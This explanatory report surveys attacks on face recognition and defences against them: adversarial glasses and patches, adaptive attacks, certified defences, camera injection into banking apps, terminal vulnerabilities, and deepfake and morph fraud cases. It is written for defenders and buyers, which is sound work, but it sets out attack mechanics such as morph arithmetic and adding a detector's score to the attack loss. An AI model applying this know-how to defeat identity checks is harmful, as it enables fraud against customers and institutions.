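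The detectors performed worst on a grid of black lines drawn over the face. Given one clean picture and one with the grid, Team-Roma's detector would rate the one with the grid as more suspicious only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stickers and patterned glasses are also large, visible shapes, so this result may be a better guide to how well they can be detected than the near-perfect results on faint noise.

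### Cleaning pictures before matching

Purification tries to remove the attack and keep the face. In the version called DiffPure, software adds random noise to the picture, then a generative model removes the noise and produces a natural-looking face. The first step has the form:

noisy picture = √a · picture + √(1 − a) · noise

With a = 0.9, the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a typical size of 0.32, where the original pixels range from 0 to 1. That noise hides a change of 0.02 to a pixel, but a sticker that changes pixels by 0.8 remains visible. Removing the sticker would take much more noise, which would also hide the details that distinguish one person from another.

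Results vary even among digital attacks. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPure raised the share of genuine pairs recognised by up to 36.6 percentage points against an attack that left faint pixel noise, but lowered it by up to 6 points against one that made visible changes, such as to apparent age. Purification could remove the noise, but a generative model would not be expected to correct the visible changes.

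Simple filters can do as well as learned ones. In the 2025 challenge, a team that blurred each picture slightly beat two entries that used a neural network to restore it, partly because the team's matcher was already more accurate, with an error rate of 4% on clean pictures against about 13% for the other two. Blurring held one impersonation attack to a 6% success rate, but the grid of black lines still prevented recognition 71% of the time. An adversarially trained entry came last, but its error rate was 39% even on clean pictures, so its result is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

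Cleaning every picture takes time and may cause false rejections. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a compromise in which the system cleans only the pictures that a detector flags. This spares most honest customers, but any attack the detector misses reaches the matcher unchanged.

### Attackers who know the defence

Many defences have looked strong only because the attacks used to test them ignored the defence. Blurring may spoil a pattern computed for sharp pictures, for example, but an attacker who expects blurring can compute one that works after it. If cleaning is random, the attacker can average over many runs, as researchers do for changes in light and angle. A detector adds another term to the quantity the attacker tries to lower:

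total loss = impersonation loss + c × detector's suspicion score

The weight c sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. This kind of attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is called adaptive. Wu and colleagues note that stronger attacks defeated many defences soon after publication, and Tong and colleagues make the same point about defences for face recognition.

*StyleAT* shows how much difference this knowledge makes. Under the strongest version of one attack, an undefended network recognised 38.0% of genuine pairs. The defended network recognised 88.9% when the attacker computed the edits on the undefended one, but only 50.0% when the attacker had the defended network. The defence therefore raised recognition by about 51 percentage points against an attacker who did not know about it, and by 12 against one who did. The 2025 challenge used only attacks computed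 on a separate network, so its results do not show how the entries would perform against an adaptive attacker.

A white-box test should cover the detector and any filters as well as the matcher. The laboratory should be suspicious if attacks do worse with more information or a larger pattern, because they are usually badly designed. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) distinguishes measuring the success of known attacks from formal analysis of the model. Only formal analysis can rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

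### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attacker within stated limits can change the decision on a particular picture, even with full knowledge of the model and the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures for which the decision is correct and the proof holds. It estimates how often the defence will hold in use, but it can't guarantee that the decision on the next customer's picture is correct, because checking that requires knowing the correct answer.

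Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, certify image classifiers against a patch with any contents, placed anywhere. The defence must assume a maximum patch size. It covers parts of the picture in turn, using masks large enough that at least one hides the whole patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and the mask moves s pixels at a time, the mask must be at least this wide:

m = p + s − 1

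For a picture of 6 × 6 pixels and a patch of 2 × 2, moving the mask two pixels at a time requires a mask of 3 × 3. The mask can cover columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, with the last position shifted to fit the edge. The same three positions apply to the rows, giving nine masks.

Suppose the picture shows Ana, and an attacker puts a patch on rows 3–4 and columns 1–2 to make the network output "Ben". The software runs the network once with each of the nine masks. Only the mask over rows 3–5 and columns 1–3 hides the whole patch. In the worst case, the network outputs "Ana" with that mask and "Ben" with the other eight, which leave some of the patch visible, so a simple vote would choose Ben.

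The software instead checks the minority answer. It keeps the mask that gave "Ana" in place and adds each of the nine masks in turn as a second mask. The first mask still hides the patch, so all nine answers are "Ana", and the software accepts that answer.

An attacker might try to exploit this rule by making the model answer "Carl" under one of the other masks. When the software keeps that mask and adds each of the nine second masks in turn, one of them hides the patch and the answer changes to "Ana". Because the answers disagree, the software rejects "Carl". If it rejects every minority answer, it returns the majority answer.

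The proof applies to a clean picture of Ana only if the network identifies her correctly under every pair of masks. When the proof applies, adding a patch within the size limit can't change the final answer, wherever the attacker puts it.

On ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 categories, the best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 20.5% against one covering a quarter. With 36 masks, each picture took about 0.67 seconds. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but reduced certified accuracy against the 2% patch to 44.3%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still describes PatchCleanser as the leading certified patch defence for classifiers that give a single answer.

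These figures don't transfer directly to faces. Patterned glasses cover 6.5% of the picture and stretch across the eyes, so a mask that hides the glasses also hides much of what identifies the wearer. The network would have to recognise the person with two such masks in place. A printed face mask covers even more of the picture than the glasses do.

A door reader also has an easier task than a classifier, because it can refuse uncertain matches. An older defence, Minority Reports, raises an alarm when the model's predictions for masked versions of a picture differ. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% against the 2% patch, with some loss of accuracy on clean pictures. An attacker can force it to raise an alarm every time, which would be dangerous in a driverless car, but at a door the alarm can send the person to a card reader. Honest users whose faces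 match poorly under one of the masks would also have to use the card, so the owner would need to measure how often that happens.

### Why small-change certificates don't cover glasses

Other certificates cover faint changes to the whole picture. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, produced one for matchers that compare templates, including those of people absent from the training data. They use a network with a property called 1-Lipschitz:

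‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

A change to the picture can never move the template by more than the size of that change, measured before the system scales the template to a standard length. To turn a template of length ℓ through an angle α of less than 90 degrees, an attacker must move it by at least ℓ × sin α, and so must change the picture by at least that much. Suppose a stranger's similarity to the victim is 0, which corresponds to an angle of 90 degrees, and the threshold is 0.23, which corresponds to about 77 degrees. The attacker must turn the template by about 13 degrees, so no change to the picture smaller than 0.23 × ℓ can succeed. Paik and colleagues found that the usual way of training face networks gave very small lower bounds on the change an attacker needs, and developed a training method that gave larger ones.

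Glasses exceed such bounds easily. A face picture of 112 × 112 pixels has 12,544 pixels, and glasses covering 6.5% of them alter about 815. With three colour values per pixel, that makes about 2,450 values. If each changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the whole change is:

0.5 × √2,450 ≈ 25

*LipNeXt* describes a certified design for image classifiers with up to two billion parameters, and reports gains of up to 8% in certified accuracy over earlier models of its kind for changes of size 1. The glasses change the picture about 25 times as much, so a certificate for changes of size 1 doesn't cover them. Wu and colleagues tested another way to certify against small changes, which adds random noise and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks with glasses.

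### Faces built from 100 scores

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tested adversarially trained and certified face models against an attack that generates a new face. The attack is "non-adaptive" because the attacker chooses all the queries before seeing any answers.

The attacker starts with a picture of the target and 100 synthetic faces that share some trait, such as being female. The matching service returns a similarity score between the target and each face. The attacker uses these scores to combine the 100 faces into a new one that has the trait but still matches the target. This is possible because k independent directions in a template of d numbers capture enough of a typical target to give an average similarity of about:

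√(k/d) = √(100/512) ≈ 0.44

One of the networks in the study accepted matches above 0.24. The attack succeeded up to 99% of the time against Amazon's face comparison service at the default threshold, and up to 41% of the time at the stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

The table shows the results for the hardened models at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. The ranges cover different models and traits.

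| Model | Genuine pairs accepted | Success with 100 scores | Success without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adversarially trained models | 13–52% | 0% | 0.2–12% |
| Certified model from Paik and colleagues | 84% | 76–91% | 12–39% |

The adversarially trained models refused 48% to 87% of genuine pairs, which would make them useless at a till. Their apparent security is also suspect, because the attack did worse with their scores than without them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the scores misled the attack because they were distributed so differently from those of the attacker's own model. An attacker who practised on a similarly trained model might therefore do better.

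The attack succeeded against the certified model without breaking its certificate, which covers small changes to an existing picture but not new faces. An attacker at an unattended camera gains little from this method, since anyone with the victim's photograph could try showing that instead. The method is more useful where a person also looks at the picture. The researchers made profile pictures that looked like other people but matched the researchers' own faces, and the pictures passed dating apps' live face checks.

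Services can return only "accepted" or "refused", but Kim and colleagues warn that this may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions, and suggest adding noise to the scores instead. They also trained an experimental matcher to work with a higher threshold, which cut the share of generated faces that matched the target from at least 97% to between 3% and 16%.

### What installed products are known to use

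All the evidence for these four kinds of defence comes from research models. NEC Laboratories America employed most of the *FACESEC* team, and Youverse, a Portuguese company, helped organise the 2025 challenge. Their involvement shows commercial interest, but not that their products use the defences. The extra neural network that Apple documents in Face ID is a form of PAD, so it doesn't show whether Apple has hardened the matcher against computed patterns.

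Companies rarely publish how they train their models, so a product may have defences its maker hasn't described. An operator should rely on a defence only if the vendor names it, identifies the product version that contains it and supplies results from an adaptive test. Those results should include the false rejection rate at the threshold the operator will use, because a matcher can resist attacks by rejecting almost everyone.

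Without such evidence, an office door is better protected by a strict match threshold and a rule that people remove hats and patterned glasses. Anyone the reader refuses can use a card. At a till, a detector can trigger a PIN request if its false alarm rate is low enough. For a banking app that accepts customers' own pictures, training the model against digital edits is worth discussing with the vendor, but only once the app can verify whether a picture came from the phone's camera.

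## Protecting the path from camera to decision

A banking app with a perfect detector of masks and photographs can still accept false video. Suppose a fraudster feeds the app a recording of the victim from a video call in place of the camera's picture. The detector correctly finds no mask or photograph, because the recording shows a live person, but it can't detect that the person was never in front of this phone.

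Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, describe this weakness in face checks for mobile apps. Some services also checked on their servers for pictures of printed photographs. That check didn't stop an attacker who supplied the victim's original image file, because the file wasn't a picture of a print.

### Three places where data can change

Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics divides the path from camera to decision into three parts, according to Biometric Update's report from FIDO's October 2026 conference. An attacker can feed the app video from a fake camera, alter the app or device so that a false picture replaces one a real camera captured, or change what the app sends to the server.

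Protecting one part of the path doesn't protect the parts before it. An encrypted connection will still deliver a false picture if an attacker substituted it for the real one inside the phone. Allgrove said vendors disagree about which parts they are responsible for, and some consider the data outside their scope once the app has processed it. A buyer should therefore have the contract state who protects each part.

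An injection attack requires at least partial control of the device, according to ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025). This control is easy to get when customers use their own phones and computers, and much harder to get at a staffed border gate. Injection takes more preparation than holding up a photograph, but Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts warn an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack on a large scale.

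### Why attacks on pixels become practical

Injection also removes most of the obstacles to using adversarial patterns at a door. In Sharif and colleagues' digital test, faint changes to a picture fooled a network. Printing would have erased those changes, but an injected picture never passes through a printer or a lens. The attacker also chooses the lighting and angle, so he can compute a pattern for one exact picture instead of averaging over many conditions.

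Faint changes of this kind are close to what certified defences can handle. A colour picture of 112 × 112 pixels contains 37,632 values. If each changes by 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, as the average pixel did in that test, the size of the whole change, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is:

(1.7/255) × √37,632 ≈ 1.3

The patterned glasses changed the image by about 25 on the same measure, far more than a certificate for changes of size 1 covers. Certificates, purification and training against faint noise therefore deserve more attention in a service that accepts pictures from customers' devices than at a door.

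To compute an adversarial pattern, the attacker still needs the recognition model, a good substitute or many queries to the system, and the server may blur away part of the pattern when it compresses or resizes the picture. An attacker who already has a video of the victim may need such a pattern only to get a deepfake past a detector.

### What each defence proves

| Defence | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
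|---|---|---|
| Matching in a phone's secure hardware | The phone recognised someone enrolled on it | That person may not be the customer |
| Picture signed by the camera | This camera took this picture | The camera may have seen a mask or screen |
| Device and app attestation | The phone runs approved software and the genuine app | Approved software can have flaws |
| False-camera detection | The video source behaves like a real camera | Software may replace the picture later |
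| Random challenge | The video responds to this session's request | A live face swap can respond too |
| Server-side decision | Nobody altered the decision on the phone | The phone may have sent false pictures |

**Matching in secure hardware** keeps the biometric data inside the phone. After a successful match, the hardware can use a private key to sign a random number that the server has just sent. The server checks the signature, so an attacker who controls the app can't just send the word "accepted". But a thief who knows the passcode may be able to enrol his own face. iPhones and Android phones let an app create a key that stops working when someone changes the enrolled biometrics, and a bank should use this option.

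**Signed captures** are protected only from the moment of signing. If the camera signs the picture, swapping it later breaks the signature, but if the app signs it, an attacker can swap the picture before it is signed. The signature should also cover a number unique to the session, or an attacker could reuse an old signed picture. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's report on the standards work consider signing in the camera's firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, so most services will have to do without it.

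**Attestation** is a signed statement about the device, backed by its hardware, that a server can check. It is stronger evidence than tests the app runs on itself, because an attacker who controls the phone can alter those tests or their results. Wang, Luo and Lau describe services that collect data from a phone's movement sensors to detect emulators, which are computers imitating phones, but this doesn't help if the attacker uses a real phone. Strict attestation can also exclude honest customers with old or modified phones, so the bank needs another way to serve them.

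**False-camera detection** looks at how the video source behaves. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues developed a version for web pages at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan (*Virtual camera detection*, 2025). The page asks the camera to change its picture size and frame rate, then measures how long the change takes and checks whether it happened. A real camera must reconfigure its hardware, which usually takes longer than the software change a false camera makes. A false camera may also report a change it hasn't made.

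The researchers collected 32,812 sessions, of which 2,812 were attacks, and used a fifth of the sessions as the test set. When they set the detector to let through 10% of attacks, it rejected 14.6% of real users. It rejected 68.3% when set to let through 1% of attacks, and 91.7% at 0.1%. Even at the loosest of these settings, an attacker with five independent tries would have a 41% chance of getting past the detector at least once. The team recommends it as one layer among several, and these figures don't support relying on it alone.

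The results may also overstate the detector's accuracy. On Linux, 225 of the 234 sessions were attacks, so the model could have scored well there partly by recognising Linux. The researchers do report better results with a larger training set. Checking only the camera's name would be much less effective, since just 26% of the attack sessions revealed the name of the false-camera software.

**Random challenges** make recordings less useful. If an app asks for a left and a right head turn in random order, an attacker with one prepared video has a 50% chance of matching the request on each try and a 97% chance of matching it at least once in five tries. With five different movements, there are 120 possible orders, and the chance over five tries falls to about 4%. ISO/IEC's draft gives more than a hundred possible orders as an example of enough variety to prevent attacks prepared in advance.

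Live face swapping gets around this, because the attacker makes the movements himself while software changes his face. Light-based challenges are harder to answer. At the FIDO conference, Stephanie Schuckers described a system that displays random shapes on the phone's screen and looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. A deepfake would have to reproduce each reflection as it appears. Schuckers considers the method a real obstacle for attackers, but Biometric Update's account gives no error rates.

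**Server-side checks** matter because the attacker may own the phone. In the most common design for mobile apps, software on the phone checks that the user is live and then sends one to three pictures to a server for matching. Wang, Luo and Lau examined 18 Android software kits that companies build into their apps for this purpose, and found insecure designs or implementations in 11. In some, the phone set which movements to request or how strict the check should be. Others protected the result of the liveness check but not the picture sent with it, so an attacker could combine a genuine result with the victim's photograph.

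Financial apps were the main users of such kits, and most of the financial apps the team identified contained an insecure one. The study dates from 2023, so it is useful for identifying which mistakes to look for, but the number of apps that make them may have changed. In a safer design, the server chooses the challenge, receives the video and makes the decision. This requires sending about a hundred frames instead of a few, which is slow on a poor connection. The server should also verify that the video, the challenge and the account belong to the same session.

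### Built-in face unlock, apps and web pages

A bank that relies on a phone's built-in face unlock never receives the customer's face data. The FIDO Alliance calls this local mode and requires it for biometric components built into FIDO authenticators, the devices that log people in without a password. For a returning customer on a phone the bank already recognises, this is usually better because an attacker must attack each phone separately.

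Built-in unlock can't confirm the identity of a customer the bank has never met, because the phone has no record of whose face is enrolled. The bank then needs a picture to compare with an identity document, which in practice usually means a selfie sent to a server. The same applies when a customer moves to a new phone. If a fraudster can register his own phone by passing a weak selfie check, that phone's built-in unlock, however strong, will then accept him as the customer.

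A native app can give a bank more data for checking a selfie than a web page can. According to ISO/IEC, an app can sometimes obtain raw camera images and movement sensor readings. It can also use the phone's attestation service. A web page has less control over the camera, and a fake camera is easy to install on an ordinary computer. Phones, including Apple devices, are also vulnerable to injection, but most attacks target Android, according to Allgrove in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026).

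An attacker will choose the weakest route. If a bank accepts selfies through both its app and its website, strengthening the app achieves little until the website has similar protection or lower limits. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, advises organisations to ask vendors which signs of injection they can still detect in a browser. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the question is worth asking any vendor.

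### What an injection test involves

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a specification for these tests, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* shows that the specification excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic parts such as secure elements. A company that relies on secure hardware therefore needs a separate evaluation of that hardware. CEN approved the specification provisionally for three years, with a review after two years to consider making it a full European standard.

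The first draft of ISO/IEC 25456, the international version, builds on CEN's text. It separates the method (how the false data gets in) from the instrument (the false data itself). A good test varies both, because a product may block one false camera but fail to recognise a deepfake that arrives another way. The draft has three levels.

| Level | Methods | Types of false data | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
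| Basic | None; a declaration of conformity | None | Self-assessment, or two to three days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 2 | At least 10 | 25 days |
| High | At least 3 | At least 15 | At least 30 days |

In an injection test, the laboratory looks for any attack that works once and that it can then repeat, whereas a test for masks measures how often each fake succeeds. This approach suits injection because an attacker can send exactly the same file again, but can't hold a photograph at exactly the same angle each time. The laboratory's report therefore won't include a success rate that a buyer could compare with Android's 7%.

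The laboratory then scores the difficulty of each successful attack, adding points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and similar factors. It scores discovering the attack and repeating it separately. If an expert needs six days to find an attack using public information and ordinary equipment, that scores 3 points for time and 5 for expertise. If a moderately skilled person can then repeat it in a few hours, that adds 3 and 2. The total is 13, which ISO/IEC rate as basic, so a product that is vulnerable to this attack fails at both Substantial and High.

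An attack that scores 40 or more doesn't count against a product at the Substantial level, so the product can pass even though the laboratory broke into it. The attack is recorded as a residual risk. Buyers should ask to see these risks, especially since an attack gets easier once someone has published it or built a tool for it.

The draft also requires at least 300 attempts by real users and recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. Few banks would tolerate turning away one customer in seven. iProov (2026), a vendor, reports that its product rejected only 1.3% in an evaluation against the CEN specification, or about four in 300.

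iBeta, a US laboratory, began selling these tests in June 2026 at up to Level 3, according to Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). iBeta gives a product credit if any part of the system stops the attack, not only the component designed to do so. This is realistic, but the result may not apply when a bank builds the same component into a different app.

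iBeta expects ISO/IEC 25456 to appear in 2027. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Andrew Hughes, a committee member, expected the work to take three years, which points to 2028 because it formally began in March 2025. In February 2026 Allgrove thought the standard would need almost two more years to mature. The project page for ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still lists a working draft, so a contract signed now should refer to the CEN specification.

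It is unclear whether FIDO certification includes an injection test. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification* lists injection among the threats that the certification tests. Version 4.1 of the requirements, which FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists as active, defines injection attack detection, but its tables of laboratory criteria cover only false acceptance, false rejection and presentation attacks. Biometric Update reported in February 2026 that FIDO had added injection requirements to its programme for biometric components. Haider interprets the published face verification requirements as addressing injection without requiring an independent laboratory to attempt it. A buyer shouldn't treat a FIDO certificate as proof of an injection test unless the vendor can show the results.

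### Planning a test for one service

The tester should list every route into the service, such as the iPhone app, the Android app and the website, then attempt a replacement at each of the three places on each route. Useful false data includes a genuine recording of the victim, a prepared deepfake and a live face swap. As with masks, the tester should first confirm that each fake matches the victim. Schuckers's laboratory compared two face-swapping apps and found that one matched the target in every frame of video, while the other looked convincing at a glance but matched in none.

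The tester should also ask for adversarial examples by name, because ISO/IEC's draft lists replays, edited pictures, deepfakes, morphs and synthetic faces, but not pictures with computed changes to their pixels. Another ISO/IEC working draft, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, will provide a table for rating attacks on image recognition, including face recognition. ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* will cover tests of deepfake detectors.

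If the vendor agrees, the tester should repeat the attacks with one defence switched off at a time. When attestation blocks every attack but every deepfake succeeds without it, the service depends on a single defence, and one flaw in it would expose every account. The tester should also measure how many honest users the service rejects on each phone model and browser, since false-camera detectors depend heavily on the device. Allgrove recommends repeating injection tests regularly because the methods change quickly. A major update to the app is also a good reason to repeat them.

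### Door terminals are computers

An attacker may not need to deceive an office face reader's matcher if the reader's computer, database or network connection is poorly secured. The security company Kaspersky (2024) found 24 flaws in a ZKTeco terminal that accepts faces, passwords, electronic passes and QR codes. Distributors sell the terminal under various names.

One flaw let an attacker open the door with a specially made QR code, which the device treated as the last authorised user's. Others let an attacker copy stored biometric data, add an unauthorised person to the database or take full control of the device. An attacker could also print a stolen photograph of a user and show it to the camera, although this worked only when heat detection was switched off.

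Kaspersky's full report on Securelist, *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, traces many of the flaws to the same mistake in how the software handled its database. The terminal's design made the consequences worse because the network management service required no password by default and programs ran with the highest privileges, so a flaw in one program could expose the whole device.

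The researchers also copied the terminal's software from a memory chip, where the manufacturer had stored it unencrypted. An attacker who bought the same model of terminal might recover its face recognition network this way and compute adversarial patterns against it.

Kaspersky examined one product, so its count doesn't show how common such flaws are in other brands. It told ZKTeco about the flaws before publishing them, but did not know at publication whether fixes were available. Owners should ask their supplier which firmware version fixes these flaws, which are publicly listed as CVE-2023-3938 to CVE-2023-3943. Kaspersky also recommends placing readers on a separate part of the network, replacing default passwords, using QR codes as little as possible and turning on heat detection. It makes sense to keep the electronics that release the lock on the secure side of the door, so that nobody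 can reach them by removing the reader from the wall.

### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can also distort a picture while the camera's electronics are producing it. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, placed a copper loop within 3 cm of an unmodified Samsung phone and created faint vertical lines in its pictures. They estimate that cheaper versions of their equipment would cost about $400, including the phone. A digital signature wouldn't reveal the interference, because the camera would be signing an already distorted picture.

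The researchers pointed the phone's camera at pictures of 50 people on a laptop screen and tested seven matchers. At a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.1%, the interference had no effect on two large networks trained with the ArcFace method. A commercial matcher, VeriLook, went from rejecting no genuine pairs to rejecting 22%. DINOv3, a general image model not trained specifically for faces, rejected every genuine pair. The other three matchers' rejection rates rose by only two or three percentage points.

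Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that the best defence is a model trained with ArcFace. The evidence is weak, since one of the slightly affected networks also used ArcFace but was much smaller. They also set the thresholds from only 1,225 pairs of different people, so the threshold for a 0.1% false match rate depends on about one pair.

The study also reports that interference made some faces match other people, in up to 96% of cases for one older network. The threshold used for that figure has a false match rate of 5%, so a face compared with 49 others would match at least one of them 92% of the time by chance, if the comparisons were independent. The result is therefore weak evidence that interference helps attackers impersonate anyone, and they couldn't choose whom to match anyway.

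This method would mostly cause failed matches, so it is a greater concern for watchlist cameras than for doors or tills. The attacker would have to get the loop close to the camera. The study didn't test live faces, other cameras or a detector for fakes. Watchlist operators can reduce the risk by mounting cameras out of reach and raising an alarm when stripes appear in the picture.

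## Checking identity when an account is opened or a document issued

A secure camera and a well-designed server can establish that a picture shows a live person, but not that the name on the application is theirs. A bank or passport office decides that once, at enrolment, and every later check relies on that decision. If a fraudster enrols his own face under a victim's name, a mask detector finds no mask, a limit on attempts doesn't affect him because he gets in on the first try, and a more accurate matcher only recognises him more reliably.

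Remote enrolment usually involves checking whether the identity document is genuine and whether the face on it matches a selfie. The applicant supplies both pictures and can therefore alter either one to match the other.

### The ABN AMRO accounts

ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, asked online applicants for a selfie and a photo of an identity document, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*. In June 2026 a court in Amsterdam convicted a 34-year-old man of defrauding the bank by opening accounts with deepfakes and stolen IDs. The court counted 47 accounts, one more than the police had.

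Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, which quotes the judgment, describes three kinds of altered picture:

- a selfie that blended the fraudster's face with the face on the document
- a document on which he had pasted another photograph of the victim, taken from social media or an earlier data leak
- a document whose portrait blended the victim's face with his own

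A fraudster who alters a selfie has to get it into the bank's app in place of the camera's picture, and prosecutors said that false biometric data had entered the system by such injection. Altering the document instead makes injection unnecessary. If the portrait already contains some of the fraudster's face, he can take a real selfie with a real camera, so there is no mask or false camera to detect.

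The man got some of the documents by posing as the landlord of an Amsterdam flat on Marktplaats, a site for private sales, and asking prospective tenants for a copy of their identification. Police found 39 identity documents on his phone. People routinely send such copies to landlords, hotels and employers, so having one is weak evidence of being the person it shows.

The fraud came to light in May 2025, when an internal alert led the bank to an account with a woman's passport and a man's selfie, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. A clerk would probably have noticed the mismatch at a glance. The software could have missed it if the two faces had been blended into one image.

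The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had remotely taken over his computer and produced the images. Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* reports that on 31 March 2026 the court postponed its verdict and ordered further investigation into when and how the files had reached his phone.

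The court noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the altered pictures matched his, and that the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. It sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000. Other people lost money too, because criminals used the accounts for scams in which callers pose as a bank's helpdesk.

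Police arrested a 38-year-old co-suspect on 28 October 2026, and the court has since extended the man's detention by 30 days, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten*.

### Similar frauds in Hong Kong and Spain

In April 2025 Hong Kong police announced the arrest of eight people accused of pasting deepfake portraits onto identity cards that the owners had reported lost, then using the cards to open accounts. Ma reports in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that 30 of 44 recorded attempts succeeded. This 68% success rate is not specific to any product and excludes attempts that nobody noticed. Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told Ma that the banks "have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces". They could compare the card with the selfie, but had no independent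 picture of the cardholder.

Police broke up a second group that October. Its members had combined their own features with the portraits on lost cards, then submitted the altered cards with selfies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. The HK$190 million (US$24.4 million) given in news reports was the total that passed through accounts held by recruited stooges, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2026. The group used the altered cards to open 19 accounts and apply for loans and credit cards involving about HK$220,000 (roughly US$28,000).

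Police in Murcia, Spain, arrested a man who had tried 38 times, under more than 30 identities, to obtain electronic signature certificates, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026). He altered his face live with face-swapping software, which failed for a moment and showed his real face. Several of the attempts had succeeded, and he also used forged documents, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Identity Fraud Uncovered in Spain* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. A certificate obtained this way lets its holder sign documents online in the victim's name, so one mistake at enrolment can lead other organisations to accept the same false identity.

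The Dutch and Spanish frauds were both discovered because a fraudster made a mistake, after other attempts had already succeeded. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common such fraud is, since more careful fraudsters may never be caught.

### How one picture can match two people

A picture that blends two faces is a morph, and the arithmetic of templates shows why it works. In the first worked example, the user's template was (2, 1, 2) and the stranger's was (2, −2, 1). They scored 0.44 with each other, below the threshold of 0.60. Suppose a morph of the two has a template halfway between them. Adding the two lists gives (4, −1, 3), which points in that direction and has a length of √26, or about 5.10. The scores are:

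user and morph: (8 − 1 + 6) / (3 × 5.10) = 0.85

stranger and morph: (8 + 2 + 3) / (3 × 5.10) = 0.85

Both people pass, and both would still pass at a threshold of 0.80. In general, if two people's templates have a similarity of s, a template halfway between them has this similarity to each:

√((1 + s) / 2)

For two people whose faces have nothing in common, s is about 0 and the result is 0.71. This is well above Rahimi and colleagues' ArcFace threshold of about 0.41 at a false match rate of 0.1%. The morph can therefore match both people even if they don't look alike, and resemblance mainly helps it get past a human.

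Real morphs usually score lower, because software blends the pictures rather than the templates, and because a new photograph never matches an old one perfectly. If someone's new photographs score 0.70 against their old ones, their score against the morph falls to about 0.71 × 0.70, or 0.50, which is still a match.

The same calculation suggests why better matchers haven't solved the problem. If a new network raises the score between a person's old and new photographs from 0.70 to 0.90, their score with the morph also rises, from 0.50 to 0.64. The operator could set the threshold above 0.64, but would then refuse some travellers with old or poor passport photographs.

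NIST's measurements fit this account. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that Mei Ngan of NIST presented results for five leading developers in May 2026. Over seven years, their matchers had become much better at recognising people but had improved little, if at all, at resisting morphs.

### A morphed passport at an automatic gate

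The Dutch and Hong Kong groups had to alter documents, which left traces that a document check could find. A morphed passport, however, is a genuine document. An accomplice with a clean record applies in his own name and submits a photograph that blends his face with a wanted man's. The photograph looks like the applicant to the clerk, so the office issues the passport, and its chip holds the morph with the issuing state's digital signature.

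The wanted man takes the passport to an automatic gate. The gate reads the chip and finds the signature valid, because the state did produce the data. It takes his picture, which shows a live face, and the matcher scores it above the threshold. The border system looks up the name on the passport and finds the accomplice's clean record. The accomplice can use the same passport on another day.

Giving the accomplice's face more weight in the blend makes the clerk less likely to object, but it also makes the morph less similar to the wanted man. If the accomplice's face has twice the weight and the two men's own templates have a similarity of zero, the morph's template has a similarity of 0.89 to the accomplice's but only 0.45 to the wanted man's. Any ordinary difference between photographs could then push the wanted man's score below the threshold at the gate.

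### Detecting morphs from one photograph or two

CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* explains that some morphs leave visible flaws, such as odd textures around the eyes or lips, while others deceive both people and software. Single-image detection looks for such flaws in the submitted photograph alone. A passport office can use it before issuing a passport, which is the best time to catch a morph. As with texture-based mask detectors, a model trained on the traces of one morphing program may not recognise those of another. Image quality also matters, and NIST (2020) added pictures to its tests to measure the effect of resolution.

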